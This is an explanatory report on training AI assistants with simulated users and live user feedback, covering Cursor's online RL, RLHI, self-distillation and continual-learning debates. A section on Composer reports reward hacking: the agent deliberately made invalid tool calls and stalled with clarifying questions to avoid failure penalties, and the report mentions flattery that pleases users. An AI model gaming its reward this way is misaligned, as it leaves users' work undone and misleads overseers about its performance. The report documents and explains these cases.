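In one test, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and guessed which of two replies was real. They picked the simulated reply 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions, which is the rate expected by chance. The chat result is slightly odd, since even a perfect imitation should score 50%. The simulator may have learned what people expect a human message to look like.

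People's inability to spot a simulated reply isn't strong evidence that the reply is realistic, because they picked the simulated chat reply 49% of the time even before the extra training. The test also used single replies in real conversations, so it could not show whether a simulator would stay realistic after several exchanges with a new assistant.

### Talking to a deliberately bad assistant

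An assistant changes as it trains, so a simulator has to react sensibly to behaviour missing from its own training data. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this at Google in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling participants, they gave about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched a poorer version of the catalogue. Participants later reviewed their conversations and recorded how they had felt at each point. Frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one.

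The researchers then gave simulators data only from conversations with the good assistant and had them talk to the bad one. This method, called counterfactual validation, tests how simulated users react to an assistant that their data never included. A role-player with no human data stayed polite and patient. Two other simulators, one fine-tuned on the real conversations and one that looked up similar conversations before writing each message, became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had.

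Neither imitated a person convincingly. A classifier identified nearly all the simulated conversations, partly because their grammar was too good and their turn-taking too regular. But a simulator may not need to fool a classifier to be useful for training. In an article about the same project, Meshi and Goldman (2026) say nobody yet knows how realistic one needs to be. The simulator from Suh and colleagues improved the assistant, although most of the simulator's conversations failed the later validity test, which covers following the user's goal as well as sounding human.

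### Simulators need new conversations

Errors in simulated replies build up over a conversation. If each reply had a 90% chance of being realistic, 66% of conversations would be realistic after four replies. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from different points in real conversations and simulating only the next few messages. This limits the errors, but the assistant may not learn to ask questions that help only much later in the conversation.

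One proposal is to release each improved assistant to people, collect the new conversations and retrain the simulator on them. This would keep the simulator up to date with the assistant's behaviour, but it would bring back some of the cost and delay that simulation was meant to remove.

It is unclear how often a simulator needs new data. Suh and colleagues' best simulator was trained on chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from between April 2023 and May 2024. The assistant trained with it did just as well with a second simulator, which was based on later conversations with other models, so English-language chat data seems to stay useful for some time. UserLM-8B's results in customer service suggest that data from one kind of task may not help much with another.

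Researchers still collect human data for simulators, and some of it takes people more effort than ordinary chat. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator partly on users' own explanations of why they sent each message. For *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), paid participants had a second round of shopping conversations under the ConvApparel rules. Naous and colleagues expect developers to still have to work directly with experts in fields such as law and science.

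Simulation saves human effort mainly because developers can reuse a simulator trained on one set of real conversations. Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on 268,636 real conversations, while one run of assistant training used only about 100,000 simulated ones. The saving grows as developers use the simulator for more runs and more assistants. The simulator was also cheap to build because the real conversations came from WildChat, whose users were chatting for their own purposes and didn't have to be hired.

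People can then test the finished assistant for much less than it costs to train it. Suh and colleagues paid 283 participants $10 each, about $2,800 in total, and found no detectable benefit from training with the basic role-player. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of work, with simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. Companies with a popular product can also train on replies from their real users. Cursor chose to do this partly because its users are so hard to simulate.

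## How do released products already learn from their users?

The coding company Cursor has trained two of its models on users' reactions, releasing new versions several times a day. This is deployment learning, or updating a model's weights from its interactions with real users after release. It relies mainly on implicit feedback, which is user behaviour that suggests whether they are satisfied, such as keeping an edit or repeating a request. Users give this feedback while doing their own work, so the developer doesn't have to hire labellers or wait for their labels.

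### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, the model receives 1.4 million requests, the number of comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, in about five minutes. But many requests lead to no suggestion, and people put much less thought into accepting a suggestion than a labeller puts into comparing two long answers.

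Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so showing nothing is better. The break-even point is 25%, and a developer can move it by changing the rewards. Rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection would raise it to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

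According to Jain, the rival product GitHub Copilot filtered out unwanted suggestions in 2022 with a separate small model. This model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained its suggestion model to decide when to show a suggestion, so that the decision could draw on what the model had learned about code.

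Cursor's training method makes suggestions more likely if they earned a high reward. The method is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handled 25 to 33 million requests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The training therefore seems to have mainly removed unwanted suggestions rather than added useful ones.

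### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. No single keypress shows whether it did well, so Cursor combines several signs of satisfaction. Jackson and colleagues described the training cycle in March 2026:

1. Programmers use the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
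3. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model that Cursor is training. Each programmer's response is a noisy signal, because they may delete a good edit after a change of plan or keep a bad one without noticing the mistake. Jackson and colleagues say that training needs large batches to make progress, and that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

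They compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before the user gets a response | −10.3% |

These changes are small enough that only a product with many users could measure them. If 10% of conversations had included a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% reduction would bring the share down to 9.7%. Cursor would need about 140,000 conversations with each version to detect that difference by the usual standard.

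Cursor was reporting on its own product and gave no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error. It also based part of the reward on the model's edits, so an increase in the number of edits that users keep may partly show that the model got better at earning the reward, not necessarily at writing better code. Reviews by programmers who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

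Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to make feedback rarer. Longer tasks could also make such a fast cycle hard to maintain, because many would finish and produce feedback only after Cursor had replaced the checkpoint that started them.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward.

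Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. For a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call scores 0, so it earns more than a real attempt would on average. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the training data and treating them as failures.

In the second case, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never shifted back towards editing, however often the model asked, so without a change to the reward, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

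Both hacks let Composer avoid the penalty for failure. Cursor Tab can avoid it by design by showing nothing, because programmers can then carry on typing. But if a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent does nothing, the programmer still has the bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation but is also easier to catch. Every part of the system that collects and scores feedback can contain a loophole, but real users notice when the work doesn't get done. Users are a weaker check when they like the behaviour, as they may with flattery.

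### Using what people write back

When a user keeps an edit, the developer learns little more than that the user accepted it, but users who write a reply often explain what was wrong. Several research groups have tried to learn more from these replies, although none of the experiments below trained a model on feedback from live users.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) first measured how often people give such feedback, using GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or more detail, and only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were corrections or refinements, so feedback is especially common in long conversations.

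Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, turned these messages into training data with a method called RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction):

1. The model reads a response and the user's follow-up, such as a request for more statistics, and rewrites the response accordingly.
2. A reward model scores both versions. The method drops the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and a second filter removes other poor examples.
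3. The policy trains with DPO to prefer the rewrite. During training it also sees a summary of what the user has liked in past conversations.

An AI judge then compared responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the original ChatGPT responses, using conversations held out from training. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before training and 52.0% afterwards. In a separate study, ten people judged 50 responses each in the same type of comparison and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 72.6% of the time.

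But much of the improvement didn't depend on the users' feedback. Training on rewrites that the model made without seeing the follow-ups produced about 70% of the full gain, raising its win rate to 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard chat benchmark, rewrites with and without the feedback gave almost the same score, at 35.2% and 34.7%.

Much of the improvement also came from the reward model's quality filters. Without them, the method improved results on the user-based test by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 23.4 with them. Users sometimes ask for harmful things, contradict themselves or write unclear requests, and without filters the model learns from those messages too. Training on conversations with 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people.

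The users in this experiment were real, but they weren't replying to the responses in the training data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama recreate the assistant's side of each conversation. A complaint about a missing example might follow a response that already contains one. Feedback on the model's own responses might work better, and Jin and colleagues expect major gains from using the method in a live product.

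For maths, they simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The locations of the mistakes came from an existing dataset in which people had checked every step of the solutions, so the experiment still relied on human judgement.

### What the model would have written in hindsight

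RLHI needs a rewritten response and a reward model to check it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a method that uses the user's reply more directly. A language model can often identify its mistake after reading the user's complaint, so the method trains the model to write what it would have written if it had been given the reply in advance. This is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher.

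Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for YES or NO only. A program goes back to the model's original answer and calculates the probability of each token twice, first with the original conversation and then with the user's objection added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is:

ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

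If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 40% to 5%, the signal is ln(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, and training makes that token less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 90% to 95%, the signal is about +0.05, and training barely changes that token's probability.

Self-distillation gives each token its own signal, instead of one preference label for the whole response. It also doesn't need a labeller, a reward model or a second response. If the user moves on to an unrelated question, the signals are close to zero, because the new question contains almost no information about the old answer.

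Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on real conversations from WildChat. They first trained on 14,000 conversations, containing about 50,000 user replies, that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
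|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score, but only by 1 to 3 points. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1 on maths and coding. When the researchers trained it to imitate the assistant's responses from the same conversations, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. The useful information was therefore in the users' replies, not the assistant's responses. Those responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment also used off-policy data.

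The same method adapted much faster to a single user's preferences, but that user was simulated by another language model. The simulated user preferred concise, casual answers that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, the trained model won over 85% of comparisons with its original version, and after 200 it won over 95%. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the trained model soon adapted to the new ones.

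Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a cheerful style in 2019, so 200 interactions is a large improvement, but the tests aren't equivalent. The 2026 model started out far more capable, and the same language model played the user and judged the results. A simulated user with three fixed preferences is also easier to learn from than a person whose preferences depend on the task.

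Cursor used a similar technique for Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the training system inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the agent made a mistake. The model then learns to behave as it would have with the hint. Cursor described this as a way to correct mistakes during training, and didn't say that the hints came from users.

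### Saving a note or changing the weights

A product can learn from its users without changing the model's weights. It can save a note such as "prefers short answers" in a memory file and add it to future prompts, and its developer can rewrite the instructions the model receives at the start of every conversation.

| What changes | Who normally benefits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A user's memory file | That user | Notes take up space in each prompt |
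| The developer's instructions | Everyone | Someone has to work out what to write |
| The model's weights | Everyone who uses that version | Nobody can easily read or delete a lesson |

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with weight updates for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The system learns from each user reply in two ways. A judge model uses the reply to rate the agent's last action as good, bad or neither. If the reply also explains what the agent should have done, the judge turns it into a short hint for self-distillation. The model trains after every 16 samples while still serving users.

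A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model played three users working with maths problems. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response suited the user three times in a row. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method | All users share one model | Separate model for each user |
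|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from verdicts and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 |
| Weight updates from verdicts only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weight updates from hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining verdicts with hints worked best because verdicts are available more often and hints contain more detail. Weight updates were faster than memory only when the three users shared a model instead of each having their own, perhaps because their preferences overlapped.

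The preferences in this test were also very simple. The student objected to things like bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted at least 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". A note could have recorded any of these after one correction, so a better memory system might have needed far fewer than 15 sessions. Real preferences are often harder to put into words. In the self-distillation experiment, updating the weights worked as well as putting a full description of the user's tastes in the prompt, and sometimes better.

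Notes can also be a first step towards updating the weights. Microsoft researchers tested this in Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. Their method works in rounds:

1. The model attempts a series of tasks and receives feedback in words, such as a message that a move hit a wall.
2. After each attempt, it adds one or more general lessons to a list.
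3. The model trains to respond without the list as it would have responded with it.
4. The developer releases the new version, which makes better attempts and produces better lessons.

In the experiment, the models played two small puzzle games without knowing the rules, and no real or simulated people took part. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a 6-by-6 grid. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3-by-3 grid while avoiding holes. The table shows the share of games won after one round.

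| What the model learned from | In the prompt | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban: full records of earlier games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban: lessons from earlier games | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake: a larger model's lessons | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| Frozen Lake: the model's own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Without any of this help, the models won 7.5% of Sokoban games and 7.3% of Frozen Lake games. Full records were almost useless for updating the weights, probably because the useful information was hard to pick out from the detail. Training the lessons into the weights worked better than listing them in the prompt, where the benefit levelled off as the list grew. A model also learned more from its own lessons than from those of a larger model, whose strategies may have been too difficult for it. The models' ability to follow ordinary instructions hardly changed.

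These results support saving notes immediately and training the model on the useful ones later. But the games gave clear and truthful feedback after every move. People can be vague or wrong about what they want, and a lesson from one user may be bad advice for another.

Google researchers have proposed a similar process called "sleep", which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented on 27 October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. While in use, the model keeps new information in short-term memory. During a scheduled break, it moves that information into newly activated parts of the network and trains on examples it generates. In one test, a model learned several unfamiliar languages in turn with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The tests covered translation, documents and maths but not reactions from users,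 and Google hasn't said that any of its products work this way.

### What companies have disclosed

As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have described any system that updates a flagship model's weights from users' reactions every few hours. Meta's roughly monthly updates in *CharacterFlywheel* used product conversations as prompts, but Meta still paid people to compare the responses.

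Even at Cursor, much of the feedback affects the model indirectly. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) summarises a talk by Lee Robinson, who works on Cursor's models. Users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and leave comments. Cursor sorts these reports by the weakness they reveal, which helps its engineers decide what to test and which practice tasks to create. The model then trains on those tasks, many of which a program can check. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial coding tasks as the previous version, according to The Indian Express.

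This indirect route is slower, because engineers have to interpret the feedback before the model can learn from it. But one complaint can lead to a task that the model attempts thousands of times, and a mistaken or malicious complaint doesn't change the weights directly.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote that "a lot of Cursor data" had also gone into supplementary training for a much larger model, a 1.5-trillion-parameter version of Grok. He didn't specify whether this meant users' reactions, their code or something else. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026). While the purchase was under way, Cursor's engineers discovered a potential problem, and staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI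 Training*.

Smaller companies can now buy tools for deployment learning instead of building them. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, has raised $45 million for its deployment learning platform. A client chooses an open model and connects the platform to its product. The platform then collects data on the model's performance and retrains the model automatically. Clients include Harvey, which uses the platform to teach models to analyse contracts, and Rogo, which uses it for valuing businesses. Expert labellers are expensive in these fields and simple automatic tests are rare, so feedback from professionals who already use the product could be especially valuable.

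## Would better sample efficiency move training into live use?

If a model could learn a skill from 20 examples instead of 20,000, a single user could teach it in a day, but so could a single paid expert before release. Better sample efficiency would therefore move training into live use mainly for things a developer can't find out anywhere else, such as how one company handles refunds.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, expects a bigger shift. He sets out his argument in two 2026 essays for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI* and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*:

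1. Current training needs tasks that a model can attempt hundreds or thousands of times from the same starting point.
2. Much valuable work doesn't allow this. An election happens once, so a campaign can't try a thousand strategies on the same voters.
3. The information a model needs for such work appears only on the job. It includes how an organisation really operates and which mistakes the model makes there.
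4. One job produces little data.
5. A model can therefore learn on the job only if it needs little data.

In Patel's scenario for late 2027, models improve mainly through the work they do after release. He estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing to run models for users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the models.

### Tasks that a computer can replay

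Patel's evidence for the need to replay tasks comes from computer use, in which a model operates websites and apps as a person would. In mid-2026 Patel judged that progress had been much slower there than in coding, even though checking whether the model ordered the right item is often easy. A developer can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout.

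Developers build copies of websites instead. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build these copies itself, so the obstacle may be temporary for computer use. He mentions other reasons for the slow progress, such as a shortage of good image and video data in initial training.

A developer can't copy a real business launch or court case and replay it. The result may take years to appear, and it shows only what happened after one series of decisions. With a thousand replays, the developer could compare attempts that differed in a single decision and see which decisions mattered.

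AI companies are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will teach general skills that carry over to other tasks. If they are right, a newly released model will already be competent at most jobs and have less to learn on the job. Patel calls this an open question but doubts it will happen, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remarked that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. That remark is weak evidence about whether skills transfer between jobs, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. He had raised a related doubt in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that training skills into models one by one makes little sense if a human-like learner is close.

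### Do models need a million times more data than people?

Patel estimates that models train on close to a million times as much language as a person takes in. He assumes a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is about 500,000 times, so a million-fold gap would require about 200 trillion.

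Critics object that people also learn from their senses. Patel estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sight and sound are included, which could cut the gap to about a thousandfold. Other ways of counting remove the gap entirely. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 12 years of waking life, that is about 250 terabytes, more than ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel replies that the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else.

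Another objection is that evolution has already done much of the training. Patel answers that the human genome is far too small to store a trained brain. Its 3 billion letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the largest models take up terabytes. But a few useful innate expectations could take up little space and still save a lot of learning, and people acquire many more in childhood. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues found that much of people's speed at a simple video game came from what they already knew. When the researchers altered the game so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and enemies, the time needed to finish it rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

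Could the gap simply reflect the brain's size? It has at least 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do need less data, and the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, shows by how much:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments.

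When a developer divides a computing budget in the best way between size and data, the size term A/Nᵃ equals b/a times the data term B/Dᵇ. With the published values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it is 0.82 times as large. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of:

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

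Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size alone can't close a gap of thousands or more. One reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that the formula measures how well a model predicts the next word, a task people do badly. Another pointed out that a small drop in prediction error might greatly improve how quickly a model learns new tasks.

The million-fold figure also leaves out learning within a conversation, where a model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example. It compares a whole childhood with a model's whole initial training, neither of which has to be repeated for each new job. Live learning depends more on how much additional data a trained model needs to learn one more skill. Patel argues that this amount is high too, because companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model a skill that an educated person could learn from far fewer teachers. That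 comparison is more relevant but still inexact, since the companies want a model that works reliably for millions of customers.

### One user or a thousand

Suppose a skill takes 20,000 interactions to learn, and each user supplies 20 a day. One user would need 1,000 days to teach it, or 1,000 users could teach it together in one day. If the skill took only 20 interactions, one user could teach it in a day.

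| Interactions needed | One user | A team of 50 | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 days | 20 days | 1 day |
| 2,000 | 100 days | 2 days | Less than a day |
| 200 | 10 days | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| 20 | 1 day | Less than a day | Less than a day |

Pooling helps only if everyone is teaching the model the same thing. Cursor's suggestion model can learn from all its users at once because every request tests the same thing, whether the programmer will accept an edit. If the 1,000 users worked for 20 companies with different rules for approving expenses, only 50 people would be teaching the model each company's rules. A model trained on feedback from all 1,000 might learn an average that suited none of the companies.

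At 2,000 interactions per skill, a team of 50 could teach the model the team's own rules in two days. At 20,000, it would take 20 days, which might still be worthwhile for a rule that lasts for years. A lone specialist would need almost three years to provide 20,000 interactions, and the work might have changed by then.

The table's figures are for short tasks that users can judge at once. Patel imagines an AI that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so collecting 20 verdicts would take 20 weeks. To avoid that wait, he would use the verdict only to decide whether to keep what the model learned that week. Self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, could then move the week's lessons into the model's weights.

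Someone also has to check that an update helped. However efficiently the model learns, one user making 20 comparisons a day would need 39 days to detect a 55% preference for the new version, or just under ten days to detect a 60% preference. A developer could shorten the wait by testing the learning method across many workplaces, but this would show only that updates help on average, and one company's update might still be bad.

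### When paid training would be cheaper

Better sample efficiency would also make training before release cheaper. In the earlier example of a doctor comparing treatment plans, each comparison cost $60. Teaching a skill would cost $1.2 million if it took 20,000 comparisons, but if it took only 20, it would cost $1,200 and take one doctor less than seven hours. At that price, a developer would have little reason to let the model practise on real patients' treatment plans.

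Simulating users would also cost less. A developer who needed 200 practice conversations instead of 100,000 could pay people to take part in all of them and avoid the simulation gap.

Where a model learns would then depend on where the information is:

| What the model has to learn | Where the information is | Where the model would probably learn it |
|---|---|---|
| How to write a clear report or apply a tax rule | In books, examples and experts' knowledge | Before release |
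| How one company approves refunds | In that company's records and staff | At the company |
| Whether customers will buy a new product | Nowhere until the product goes on sale | In live use |
| Whether an explanation helps students a month later | Nowhere until a month has passed | In a paid trial or in live use |

A company could also write its refund rules into the prompt. Live learning would be most useful for habits that staff follow but have never written down.

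Patel accepts that much office work is common enough for developers to teach it in advance. Even very inefficient training can be profitable, because a company trains a model once and then spreads the cost over billions of sessions. In a reply to the essay, Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, compares the focus on sample efficiency to a career spent fixing weaknesses instead of building on strengths. He thinks current methods are already enough for a technological revolution, and that nobody can predict when a breakthrough in learning will come. Patel agrees that companies should keep scaling what works, but thinks the gap shows what they still have to solve.

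Cursor's products also show that a model can learn from live use with a sample-inefficient method if enough users do similar work. A more efficient method would mostly change what the model can learn, from habits shared by thousands of people to those of one team.

### Could a longer memory be enough?

A model that keeps everything it has seen on the job in its context might never need its weights updated. Amodei has suggested that learning in context may be enough. A job that produced 30,000 tokens of text a day would produce 15 million in 500 days, about seven times the largest context windows that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026. Screen recordings would fill that space much faster. By Patel's count, an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so 15 million tokens would hold less than two working days.

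Models already learn far more efficiently from context than from training, but learning from context takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for every token in its context. At that rate, 15 million tokens would take up 4.8 terabytes, 34 times as much as the model's weights. Training stores an average of only 0.075 bits per token in the weights. Patel concludes that lasting learning needs some form of compression, and notes that researchers already have several ways to shrink the stored context.

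Written notes are another form of compression. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that they will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 as models get better at deciding which notes matter. It reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note, while Claude ignored it.

Patel doubts that notes can teach skills. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once and then write down what went wrong for the next beginner. The comparison fits much office work less well, because a note such as "send invoices over $5,000 to the finance director" contains the whole lesson. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues more generally for changing the weights, suggesting that context probably only lets a model recombine ideas it already has, while training could create new ones.

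The experiments in the previous section give weak support to both sides. Weight updates worked better than notes in two puzzle games, but no better than a memory system when each simulated user had a separate model. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context. If that approach works well enough, live use could supply a lot of information without much training happening there.

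The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks other weaknesses matter more for many useful tasks. In 2025, responding to an earlier essay by Patel, he argued that AI models failed at long software projects mainly because they got confused or worked badly as agents, not because they couldn't learn on the job. Agents have since become much better at such projects without learning from each workplace, which supports his view. He also thinks models need to get better at judging their own work. Someone who can tell that a presentation went badly can learn from it without feedback, but even a model that learns efficiently will learn the wrong lesson if it misjudges its own work.

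Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best human learners. Developers can make up for inefficient learning by using more computing power and data, and by teaching a model once and then running many copies.

### Sutton's case for learning all the time

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes that no amount of training before release can be enough. He explains why in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with his former student Khurram Javed. His reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, which it has to keep adjusting to the part it is currently in.

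On this view, a model would have to keep learning even if its developers had unlimited data. An assistant that moves from a law firm to a hospital needs a different approximation, and both workplaces change. Pre-release training still gives the assistant a good start, and Javed does not object to it.

Sutton calls synthetic data, which a program generates for training, "a big mistake". A program can describe only a small and partly wrong world, and it can't reveal what a particular person is thinking. Javed adds that human experts still have to decide which of it is good. When the interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers must have corrected those simulators repeatedly after tests on real roads. He would let the agent make those corrections itself.

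Sutton and Javed also object to pooled updates like Cursor's, because a person who wants to teach their own copy of a model something specific shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 other users. But training on one person's data brings the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages what the model learned earlier. Large batches from many users reduce the damage because no single example has much influence.

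Sutton considers forgetting curable, and proposes two changes to training:

- Every weight gets its own learning speed, which the model also learns. Most weights would barely move, so a new example would change only the relevant ones.
- The network regularly gains new units with random weights. Ordinary training starts with this kind of variety but gradually uses it up.

The second idea is part of an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Javed says developers couldn't apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, and they hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years. Their argument about a changing world is convincing for any job that keeps changing, but they haven't yet shown that their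 solution to forgetting works in a large language model.

Human learning isn't always fast either. Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and take two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet.

### Practising in a simulation the model builds

Patel proposes that a model could make up for scarce experience by "dreaming". After seeing how a workplace operates, the model would build a simulation of it, practise there and update its weights. If it rehearsed each of 20 real interactions 1,000 times in different ways, it would get 20,000 attempts from one user's day. Sutton and Javed also want agents to build their own simulators and learn from them, because an agent can correct its simulator whenever reality differs from it.

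The best evidence comes from games. Patel describes EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for every step it takes in a real one. He says it would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours. Its 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. It did very badly on some of the others, scoring about 100 in Private Eye, where the human score was about 70,000. It tended to lose at games that, like many jobs, require a lot of exploration before any reward appears.

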